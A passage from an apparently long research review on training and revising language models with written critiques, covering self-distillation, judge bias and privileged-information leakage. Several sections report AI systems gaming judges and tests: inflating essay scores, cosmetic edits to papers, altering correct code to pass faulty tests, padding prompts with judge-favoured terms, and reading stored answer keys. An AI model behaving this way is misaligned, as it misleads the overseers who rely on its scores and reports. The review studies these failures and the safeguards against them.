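Huang and colleagues also ran Critique-GRPO on these competitions, and it averaged 57.0%, no better than GRPO. This isn't quite a failed replication, because for mathematics they used brief critiques based on the correct answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best results with step-by-step critiques. Huang and colleagues also averaged scores over eight answers to each question, which makes the results less dependent on luck. Their result is still a reason to treat the larger gains with caution.

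### Asking for praise

All these methods use a score to decide which answers to reinforce. *Text2Grad* (Wang) turns critiques into numbers by linking each remark to the words it is about and rewarding or penalising those words. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy without any reward.

A feedback-conditional policy learns to write the kind of answer that would get a given critique. In training, the policy receives the critique of an answer, followed by the prompt, and learns to reproduce the answer. It also learns from bad answers, which show what leads to negative critiques. After training, the user or developer puts praise, such as "correct and clear", in front of the prompt, and the policy writes an answer to match.

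In the ideal case, the policy learns this distribution:

π(answer | prompt, critique) ∝ π₀(answer | prompt) × p(critique | prompt, answer)

The first factor is how likely the original model was to give the answer, and the second is how likely the judge is to write that critique of it. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the judge writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for right answers and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for wrong ones, so 82% of the answers that get this praise are right. A policy that has learned the distribution will answer correctly at the same rate when it is given that praise.

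With a poor judge that praises 30% of wrong answers, the second product in the formula becomes 0.24, and only 43% of the policy's answers will be right. Most of the wrong answers will be of the kind the judge tends to praise. So the policy still has an incentive to match the judge's mistakes, even without the score.

Training on existing answers raised the average score on five mathematics tests only from 27.0% to 28.8%. Luo and colleagues then had the policy write new answers with praise in the prompt, collected critiques of them, and trained the policy on the answers paired with their critiques. If one of these answers drew a complaint, the policy learned to associate it with the complaint rather than the praise. This raised the average to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. The same model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the critiques and supplied the scores for GRPO.

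The policy learned what the critiques meant. It solved 68.5% of MATH500 with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with a harsh review. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the policy's answers contained code. But many favourable critiques called an answer concise, so the policy wrote shorter answers, which earned more of the same praise and led to still shorter ones. Luo and colleagues had to remove praise about length to keep the training stable.

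GPT-5-nano gave the feedback-conditional policy lower scores than the GRPO policy, although both solved about as many problems. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking, but the score was meant to reflect overall quality, so GRPO's answers may have been better explained. The two methods also update the weights differently, so the result doesn't show what the policy would have done if it had seen critiques under GRPO.

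The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policies trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow even wrong critiques. Scoring the revisions, as RLTF does, protects against this only if the score comes from an exact check or from a judge that doesn't share the critic's mistake.

The table compares the methods on tests with known answers. Each row has its own policy and tests, so scores are mainly comparable within a row.

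| Method | Policy | Tests | Scores only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| Critique prediction | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 55.8% | 63.6% |
| Critique-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | Eight, mostly mathematics and science | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| GOLF | Qwen3-8B | Three mathematics competitions | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Five in mathematics | 38.4% | 38.7% |

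Outside the puzzles, critiques typically add a few percentage points. These gains were measured with an exact check, so they can't come from pleasing a judge.

### Writing tasks and their judges

Creative writing can't be checked exactly. Song and colleagues trained their policy on story prompts from LitBench and had a language model rate the stories from 1 to 10. They also tested the policy on WritingBench, which has 1,000 writing tasks in areas such as literature, law, finance and education.

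| Training | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Scores only | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Critiques in context | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Self-distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Critique prediction | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Song and colleagues name the model that wrote the critiques and the judge for WritingBench (GPT-4.1-mini), but not the judge for LitBench. The same model may have written the critiques and judged LitBench. If so, the policy was trained on feedback from its own judge, and some of the rise to 8.80 could reflect that judge's preferences rather than better stories.

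WritingBench partly tests this because it uses a different judge, which works from a rubric written for each task. Self-distillation's advantage over score-only training shrinks from 1.97 points on LitBench to 0.79 on WritingBench. This could be because part of the advantage came from fitting the LitBench judge. But the tasks also differ, and practice at writing stories may do little for a legal memo, so we can't tell from these figures how much each explains.

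Self-distillation also did best with a judge that had played no part in the training, which is evidence that the critiques taught the policy more than how to please one judge. Score-only training carried over less well, gaining 2.63 points on LitBench but only 0.21 on WritingBench, whereas self-distillation gained 4.60 and 1.00. However, two language models can overrate the same kind of prose, so higher scores from the second judge don't prove that the writing is better.

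Song and colleagues also used Feedback Descent, which improves a text through feedback without changing any weights, to revise the policy's instructions. The best instructions raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25, nearly as high as self-distillation did, but lowered the WritingBench score to 5.30, below the untrained model's. This isn't clear evidence of gaming, since instructions for writing good stories might well spoil a financial report. It does suggest that a high LitBench score is fairly easy to get once the policy has been told what the judge rewards.

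Huang and colleagues' experiments on open-ended tasks separate the training judge from the test judge more clearly. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supplied both scores and critiques during training, and GPT-4o judged the final tests of chat, instruction following and creative writing. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.0 with scores alone, 67.0 with Critique-GRPO and 69.3 with GOLF. Critiques of single answers, as in Critique-GRPO, therefore did not raise the average score, whereas GOLF's critiques of several answers at once raised it by about two points.

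With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the reported gain from GOLF is much larger, with the average rising from 39.9 to 50.2. But one of the six results behind the 50.2, a win rate of 69.7%, looks like a mistake. Huang and colleagues say elsewhere that GOLF improved on the baseline by 12.7% on that test, which would make the win rate about 49%. The average would then be about 47.

GPT-4o is not a fully independent judge here, because it wrote the reference answers that the policy had to beat when trained with scores alone. Huang and colleagues warn that training on critiques may reinforce the biases of the judge that writes them. A cleaner test would have several judges, including people, rate the same set of stories from policies trained with and without critiques, to vary the judge without changing the task.

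## What if only a teacher copy of the model reads the critique?

In on-policy self-distillation, the policy is the student and answers from the prompt alone. The teacher is a copy of the policy whose prompt also includes a critique or a worked solution. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for that token and the alternatives, without writing an answer itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

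"On-policy" means the student learns from answers it wrote itself, whereas RLTF self-distillation trains the policy on revisions it wrote after reading a critique.

### One sentence under two prompts

Take the answer about stale bread, which advised the user to "keep it in the fridge". The judge objected that bread goes stale faster there. Suppose the student has written "Keep it in the" and only three words can come next. The probabilities might look like this:

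| Next word | Student (sees the question) | Teacher (also sees the critique) | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| cupboard | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.51 |
| freezer | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version of the method SDPO. It minimises

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

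Here x is the prompt, y₍<ₜ₎ is the student's answer before token t, and f is the feedback. The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. In the example it is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.1 × 1.39 ≈ 0.78. At the words "Keep it in", the student and teacher would nearly agree, so those tokens would add almost nothing to the loss. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed and adjusts only the student's.

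The last column of the table serves the same purpose as the advantage in GRPO. But here "fridge" gets its own advantage, and so do words the student never wrote. The formula doesn't use a score, so the student can learn even when all its attempts fail.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n. The student's program includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher assigns lower probabilities to the few tokens that set the end of the range and leaves the other probabilities almost unchanged, although it has never seen a corrected program.

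### Program errors as feedback

The main test of SDPO used 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions. The teacher's prompt contained error messages, failed tests and, if there was one, a successful attempt by the student at the same problem. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Both methods were scored on the same problems they trained on, with half of the tests held back, so the figures mainly show how fast a policy can master a fixed set of problems.

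Error messages and successful attempts complemented each other. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the same averaged advantage, the result was worse but still better than GRPO. So some of the gain came from the feedback itself and some from directing it at particular tokens.

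SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback. Its lead over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. A teacher that always had the student's latest weights reached at most 36.1% before training broke down, while a frozen teacher reached 48.8% and one that followed the student slowly reached 49.3%.

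This feedback came from running programs. Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback could prevent learning, and they leave open whether the method works on tasks without an exact check. The method can take critiques written by a model. *MulFeRL* (2026) ran SDPO as a baseline and put critiques by GPT-4o in the teacher's prompt.

### Critiques that follow the student's steps

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared a critique with a full solution. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques using the reference solution. In each critique, the larger model copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there, staying close to the student's approach.

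Kara and Ersoy trained on 282 mathematics problems and tested on 30, with twelve answers to each. On average, 35.8% of answers were right with the step-by-step critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. By majority vote over the twelve answers, the three students solved 17, 13 and 8 of the problems, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate every method's performance because they picked the best checkpoint separately for each measure. The test set is also small.

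Their token-by-token plots suggest why the critique did better. A reference solution usually phrases things differently from the student, so the teacher lowered the probability of almost every token, even in an entirely correct answer. With the step-by-step critique, the teacher raised the probability of the tokens in correct steps and sharply lowered it for the tokens where the error was. The critique had to repeat the correct steps for this to work. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher lowered the probability of that step's tokens too. An ordinary reward model's critique rarely repeats the answer, so its signal might separate correct tokens from errors much less clearly.

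Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the teacher reacts to the student's errors. They marked the errors in wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then compared the teacher's shift just after the first error with that after sound sentences in the same answer. With the reference solution in its prompt, the teacher hardly reacted. On the puzzles, the Qwen3-1.7B teacher's shift was 0.17 standard deviations smaller at errors than elsewhere, and it made the student's wrong tokens slightly more likely. When the prompt contained a critique by GPT-5.2, the shift was 0.75 standard deviations larger at errors, and the wrong tokens became less likely.

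GPT-5.2 had no more information than the teacher, since both had seen the same reference solution. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that a model has to search for an error, which it can do while writing a critique but not while only assigning probabilities to someone else's words. Each of their critiques quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason. The quotation mostly determined where the teacher reacted, and the reason mostly determined whether it moved away from the error.

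GPT-5.2 also helped decide which marked errors counted, and this may have favoured its own critiques. But a critique also located the errors that people had labelled in a separate set of solutions. In a small training run on 320 puzzles, adding the critique-based signal beat both GRPO and distillation from the reference solution on unfamiliar problems. The student's own critiques gave most of the benefit that GPT-5.2's critiques gave.

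### Training the teacher to use critiques

SDPO does not train the teacher to read feedback. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits learning, because the critique makes little difference to the teacher's probabilities once the student has absorbed the easy corrections. Their method, VPD, alternates between training the teacher and training the student.

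In the teacher's turn, the program compares how likely a whole answer is with and without its critique C:

r = β · log( q(answer | prompt, C) / π(answer | prompt) )

Here q is the teacher, π is the student and β is a constant. Training raises r for answers that succeeded and lowers it for those that failed, by minimising

−log σ(r⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − r⁻)

where r⁺ belongs to a success, r⁻ to a failure, δ is a running average of r, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a critique points out a missing case in a program, but the teacher still finds the faulty program as likely as before. The loss then pushes it to take the remark into account. In the student's turn, the student moves towards the improved teacher as in SDPO. The two share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts.

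Li and colleagues used feedback from exact checks, comparisons with other attempts and the model's own critiques. VPD beat score-only training and earlier self-distillation on science questions and programming. Plain reinforcement learning on scores finished ahead of VPD on hard mathematics and when they started from a model with no post-training, although VPD delayed the collapse that usually occurs there.

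### What the student can't reproduce

Researchers use the term "privileged information" for anything the teacher sees but the student doesn't. Leakage occurs when the student learns shortcuts that work only with that information.

Suppose the teacher has a worked solution to each of a thousand algebra problems. The solutions all differ, and the student can't tell from the prompt what each one contains. But having any of them makes the teacher give little probability to phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The student can imitate that on every problem, so it may come to sound more certain without having learned to solve any of them.

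In their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) propose a rule taken partly from robotics. Privileged information, which only the teacher sees, helps if the student can work it out from what it will see in use, and harms if the student can only assume it. One robotics project trained a driving program with an exact map of the scene, then trained a second program, which had only a camera, to imitate the first. This worked because the camera image contained what the map had shown. For language models, Robert and Qader consider final answers the riskiest thing to give the teacher and hints, plans and error messages among the safest, though they acknowledge that experiments only partly support this ranking.

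One proposed remedy starts with a teacher that has seen only the first half of a solution, without the answer, and then adds 60% of the further shift that seeing the full solution would cause. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20%.

### Less doubt and fewer alternatives

Leakage seems to do the most harm in thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models with a teacher that had the full solution, and all five got worse on three mathematics competitions. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, saw its score fall from 37.2% to 30.8%, while OLMo-7B-Think's fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

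Distillation itself wasn't the cause. The 1.7B student improved to 39.2% when its teacher, the larger Qwen3-8B, was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher was also given the solution. Giving a self-teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the whole solution, which doesn't fit Robert and Qader's ranking of final answers as the riskiest information.

Kaur and colleagues traced the change to forks, the points where the reasoning could go several ways. They counted a token as a fork if no continuation had a probability above 25%. Putting the full solution in the prompt cut the median share of forks in a thinking model's answers from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In one correct answer, the teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. A student trained with the 8B teacher that had the solution in its prompt wrote "wait"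 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9.

The trained models matched or beat the original models when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They fell behind at 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models gained most from exploring alternatives. This fits the idea that the training removed useful doubt, but Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this caused the drop in accuracy.

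Reasoning can get shorter without becoming less accurate. SDPO's answers to science and tool-use questions were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and more accurate. One chemistry answer from the GRPO policy contained "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation four times. Removing that sort of hesitation probably does no harm.

Critiques may also affect the teacher's doubt differently from solutions. Using wrong answers to the logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues compared what the teacher would have written after errors and after sound sentences. With a critique in its prompt, its top choice became a word such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of the tokens they examined after errors and 7.7% after sound sentences. With the solution, the figure was 4.9% in both places. A critique of a wrong answer can therefore encourage doubt where it is needed. A critique that praises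 a correct answer might still discourage checking, because they didn't test that case.

### Do the teacher's probabilities track correctness?

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this with three sizes of Qwen3. On hard problems, seeing the solution raised the 4B teacher's accuracy from 1.1% to 64.2%. It also made the teacher much better at recovering from a student's error halfway through an answer. But when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, even teachers with the solution recognised only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones.

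They then checked whether the gap between teacher and student was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In most settings, the answer with the larger gap was the wrong one about half the time, which is no better than chance. A student trained on such a signal moves towards the teacher whether its answer was right or wrong.

Students often still improve, and Qiu and Agarwal found that the largest gains came from a difference in thinking mode. Qwen3 can run with or without this mode, and many experiments use a teacher with it on and a student with it off. Showing the teacher the solution made the teaching worse. At 4B and 8B, after repeated training, students gained 16.0 to 22.7 points on new problems when the teacher saw only the problem, but 5.7 to 10.7 when it also saw the solution.

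Kara and Ersoy used the same pairing of modes, so part of their 16-point lead over GRPO may not come from feedback. Their 5-point difference between critiques and solutions is more reliable, because both students had a teacher in thinking mode. Measuring what a critique contributes would require training another student with the same teacher but no critique.

Privileged information can still help, however. A variant called Purified OPSD estimates which of the teacher's preferences come from the solution alone, regardless of the problem, and discounts them. With student and teacher both in thinking mode, models trained with this variant scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than the untrained models, while those trained with the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower.

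### When the method helps

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions of about 660 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, a way of framing the problem or just its category. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points with a 4B student and 1.6 with an 8B one. The full solution remained best with the 1.7B student, perhaps because a small model can't make much use of such a short hint.

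The table shows how much the results depend on what the teacher reads. Each row has its own tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| What the teacher reads | Work | Student | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program errors and past successes | Hübotter and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 41.2% with GRPO | 48.8% |
| Critique of the student's steps | Kara and Ersoy | Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% with a full solution | 35.8% |
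| Short hint | Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 66.7% with a full solution | 68.2% |
| Full solution | Kaur and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.5% before training | 57.8% |

The method seems to work best when the feedback concerns the student's own answer and identifies the error, and when the model is strong enough to use it. It does worst when the teacher has a complete solution and the student relies on long reasoning. Critiques look like a fairly good choice by these standards, if they are correct. The critics used by Kara and Ersoy and by Maniparambil and colleagues had the reference solution, which a judge of essays or medical advice doesn't have.

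### The judge's influence without its words

A critique that only the teacher reads still influences the student. The critique about bread also included a remark that the judge prefers answers opening with a one-sentence summary in bold. Suppose this remark raises the teacher's probability of starting with the marker for bold text from 0.05 to 0.40. The marker's advantage is then log(0.40 / 0.05) = +2.08, higher than that of any word in the earlier table, so the student learns to write the bold summary without ever seeing the remark.

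This is an inference from how the method works. Experiments by Maniparambil and colleagues support one step of it by showing that the content of a model-written critique changes the teacher's probabilities in the direction the critique suggests. But those critiques were about errors in logic and mathematics, and the researchers didn't measure gaming.

*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Davion and Rui trained Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations, feedback or rephrased questions written by a larger model, by Qwen2.5-7B itself with an exact check, or by Qwen2.5-7B without one. They then measured how similar the directions of the weight changes were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. For the same kind of content, the similarity between the two self-written versions averaged 0.66, compared with 0.49 between the larger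 model's version and the unchecked self-written one. So the weights may retain traces of who wrote the context. However, the larger model was more capable and used different prompts, and with a single run per condition, we don't know how similar two runs of the same condition would have been.

Grader information may transfer even more easily than task information. The fact about fridges helps with questions about bread, but the same judge might ask for bold summaries in critiques of thousands of unrelated answers. A student that learns whatever the teacher's shifts have in common will pick up this preference quickly. Under Robert and Qader's rule, the preference would count as safe because the student can reproduce it without the critique, but the rule doesn't address whether the student should learn it.

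SDPO also has no score to filter out advice that the judge gives but doesn't reward. VPD does filter the advice, by training the teacher on which answers succeeded. But if the same judge decides which answers succeed, VPD would train the teacher to find whatever in a critique predicts that judge's approval, including the judge's own preferences.

Errors that a critic misses could also reach the policy. In Kara and Ersoy's design, the critic copies out the steps it considers correct, including any with errors it missed, and training then reinforces them. Even with the solution available, GPT-5.2 pointed to a real error in only 57% to 67% of the wrong answers that Maniparambil and colleagues gave it.

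One advantage of this arrangement over ordinary reinforcement learning is that the student has no score to maximise, so training doesn't reward it for finding weaknesses in the judge that neither the critique nor the teacher's reading of it reveals. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a mixture of SDPO and GRPO, which helped their weakest model, but using a judge's scores in such a mixture would restore that reward.

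Telling the judge to leave out its preferences would probably help, but not completely. When Tian and colleagues had a model write hints without revealing the answer, 1.4% of the most specific hints still revealed it, as did 4.2% with a smaller model. A preference is harder to recognise than an answer, especially when the judge presents it as a fault in the response.

A developer could look for such preferences before any training by using a control from Maniparambil and colleagues, in which the teacher's prompt contains a critique of a different problem's answer. If the bold marker becomes more likely with that critique too, the shift can't be a response to the answer at hand. Subtracting that shift would remove preferences that appear in all of the judge's critiques, but would leave those that appear only on certain topics. It would also remove good general advice, such as to show one's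 working.

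## Does revising in response to a judge improve the work or only its score?

A model can also revise a single text repeatedly in response to critiques while its weights stay fixed, as in Feedback Descent. If the judge's scores rise from draft to draft, the text may be getting better, or the model may be adapting to what this judge scores highly. When only the scores improve, researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because it happens within the model's context and not through training.

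In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a well-known loop in which one language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with different instructions for each role. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when a stopping condition is met. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Self-Refine's evaluation used GPT-4's scores as a substitute for human preference on every task, but blind human comparisons on only some. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that repeated refinement brought clear gains in mathematics, which levelled off early, and mixed results on open-ended tasks judged by a model.

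### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge model's scores with human ratings as an author model revised 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on points such as grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author used the scores and suggestions to rewrite the essay. Each essay went through five revisions with GPT-3.5 as both judge and author and, separately, five with GPT-4 in both roles.

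Human annotators with humanities backgrounds then rated the originals and the revisions using the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' scores, which stalled and fell at the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge still overrated the revisions, but by less, and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds.

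In one of the GPT-3.5 runs, the score rose without much improvement in the essay, which is about a student learning to lead a school choral speaking team. The judge gave it 5 for detail and criticized its lack of vivid sensory description. The author mostly reworded the existing text, and the judge raised the detail score to 8. The judge's next critique was that the essay needed deeper reflection. The author added two sentences at the end, saying that the experience had shown the importance of trust and had influenced the student's approach to challenges. These mostly restated the lesson already in the essay, but the judge praised its "deeper reflection" and raised the depth score from 7 to 9. This is critique-gaming, whether or not it was deliberate. Some of the score changes were also noise. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and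 detail from 9 to 7.

Pan and colleagues did not run a loop in which the author revised without critiques, so the experiment doesn't show how much the critiques contributed. The author also saw its scores, which may have had an effect of their own.

The essay-revision paper distinguishes its result from another 2024 study, in which models revised tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The toxicity was a harmful side effect, and the tweets may really have become more engaging. In the essay experiment, the judge and the annotators were trying to measure the same thing.

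### What the judge had seen

Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the judge, GPT-3.5, rate each essay without seeing the conversation. Its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The revised essays got inflated scores only when the judge had also read earlier drafts and its own comments on them. One plausible explanation is that a judge that has asked for reflection checks only whether the essay responds to that request, so two sentences of reflection are enough, whereas a judge that sees only the essay has to assess how reflective it is.

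The amount of shared history mattered too. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. Having the same weights can't be the whole cause, since the fresh judge had them as well. But there were only 23 essays per setting, so the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that unequal histories prevent the problem. (Training one model in both roles raises further questions, because its weights then change.)

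Shared history may matter less when the right answer is easy to check. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models could accept or reject corrections to a draft after a program had confirmed that each correction was right. Across four model families, the model that had written the draft was not detectably less likely to accept corrections than a fresh model.

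There is newer evidence that context changes a judge's scores for quality. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 under two kinds of prompt. One contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The other also labelled the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a low earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random. The extra information lowered the average score from seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

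In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have been reacting more to being told that the text had failed before than to the score itself. On one summarisation task, neither an instruction to ignore the history nor a request for step-by-step analysis reduced the effect. Leaving the history out of the prompt avoids it.

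The bias also made mistakes harder to correct. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the other model's label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low earlier scores, which pulled the new scores down, whereas scores in the essay experiment went up. In both cases, the score partly measured the text's history rather than its quality.

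### Revision with current models

No one seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and human raters, but several studies from 2026 cover parts of it.

A current model can polish a text without critiques. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of research papers ten times in a row. The changes became tiny within a few rounds. A Gemini model compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and chose the tenth revision every time. No humans rated the versions, so the preference may partly reflect a bias that the two models share. Still, a rising score in a loop with critiques is weak evidence that the critiques helped if the model could have raised the score without them.

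Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, used human raters. Finance professionals compared three AI-written business briefs on each topic, voted for the best and wrote comments. A model then made two separate revisions of the winning brief, one using the comments and one based only on which brief had won, which meant inferring the reasons. Another 100 professionals, who didn't know which version was which, gave the originals an average of 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on comments 7.33 and those based on votes 7.29. Both kinds of revision improved the briefs, but the comments made no measurable difference to the average score compared with votes alone. The study had no version revised without expert input, so it doesn't show whether the votes mattered.

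*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether critiques help a writer win over a judge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were told to rewrite 120 conference papers, changing the presentation but not the methods or findings, and five AI reviewers scored the results. Emphasising the evidence already in a paper raised its score by up to 0.93 points, depending on the rewriter and the reviewer. But a rewrite guided by a reviewer's critique did not consistently score higher than a second rewrite without one. This suggests that a strong model can already do much of what raises AI reviewers' scores without seeing a critique. The study doesn't show what would happen over many rounds of revision, or for a judge with unusual preferences.

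Critiques seem more open to gaming when they list specific faults that a small edit can remove. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured such faults in 390 AI-generated papers, including sentences copied from earlier sections and tables that the rest of the paper never mentions. The researchers gave a Claude model each fault's definition and location and asked it to revise the papers. The fault scores fell, but often without a real repair. When it removed a repeated sentence, the model also dropped four citations. To address a table that was never mentioned, it scattered references to three sections, three tables and two figures through the conclusion.

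Oh and colleagues then added a second model that checked every edit against the original paper, the code and the experiment's results, and reversed any without support. They also set no target score. This time, the revision cut the repetition, kept the citations and added one reference where the table supported a claim.

In a comparison of the system with and without the check, choosing by score alone would have meant picking the worse version. Without the check, the papers ended up closer to human-written ones on the fault measures, at a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.17 with the check. But 23% of the revision rounds without the check broke a rule meant to protect the paper's content, and none did with it.

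Models also adapt to feedback that is wrong. According to *COBALT* (2026), even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy faulty tests. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models exploited flaws in written criteria in 50–70% of cases. Having the model criticise its own answer and then repair the criteria typically reduced this exploitation by over 90%. Designers have become more cautious, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that almost all new systems base their critiques on something outside the model, such as the result of running a program.

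### Loops that rewrite prompts

The text being revised can also be a prompt, and then a single edit affects every later answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in a business, mostly for reviewing contracts. In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses why an agent failed, a second proposes a change to the agent's prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the proposal. A coordinating agent applies the approved changes and tests the result.

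In one loop, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. Without any training, the optimising model changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. This persuaded that particular judge, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

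Wahi also describes one way critiques could cause this. When the Teacher rejects a proposal, the optimising model gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections. A proposal that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at satisfying this Teacher. Wahi offers this as a warning, without measurements. No loop ran with the objections hidden, and Wahi says nothing in the history of changes had pointed the optimising model to the judge's favourite terms. So the jump to 80.0% is evidence that such loops can game a judge, but not that critiques cause the gaming.

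Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. On the largest, with 100 cases, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as the study's one defensible sign of general improvement. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. A held-out set also mainly guards against memorising the cases. If the same judge marks both sets, a change that fools the judge will raise both scores.

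PROCTOR has five safeguards:

1. The agent runs in a sealed environment. In earlier runs, agents had found stored answer keys and scored 100% on a suite where they managed only 68.1% without them.
2. The models that diagnose, propose and grade have no tools, see only the training cases, and start afresh in each iteration.
3. Fixed rules limit the size of each change and reject any that breaks the prompt's format. The Teacher can't overrule them.
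4. The held-out cases stay the same throughout, and the system reports only the overall pass rate on them.
5. Each suite includes a "canary", a case that no honest agent could pass. The first was an accident, a case whose answer key treated a full stop as a fatal violation. A perfect score now triggers an investigation.

Over about fifty iterations, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six of these cases, the Teacher had approved a change that then made performance worse, once cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi lists no mechanical remedy for some failures, such as a judge that ranks trivial faults above serious ones.

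Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated the quality of 54 code repositories. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric did not help. With the same rubric, having the judge write its reasons before its scores raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. This meant five more repositories matched, or three more than with the original prompt. A model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The result is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding about critiques and accuracy, but adds only a little evidence for it.

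### Telling improvement from inflation

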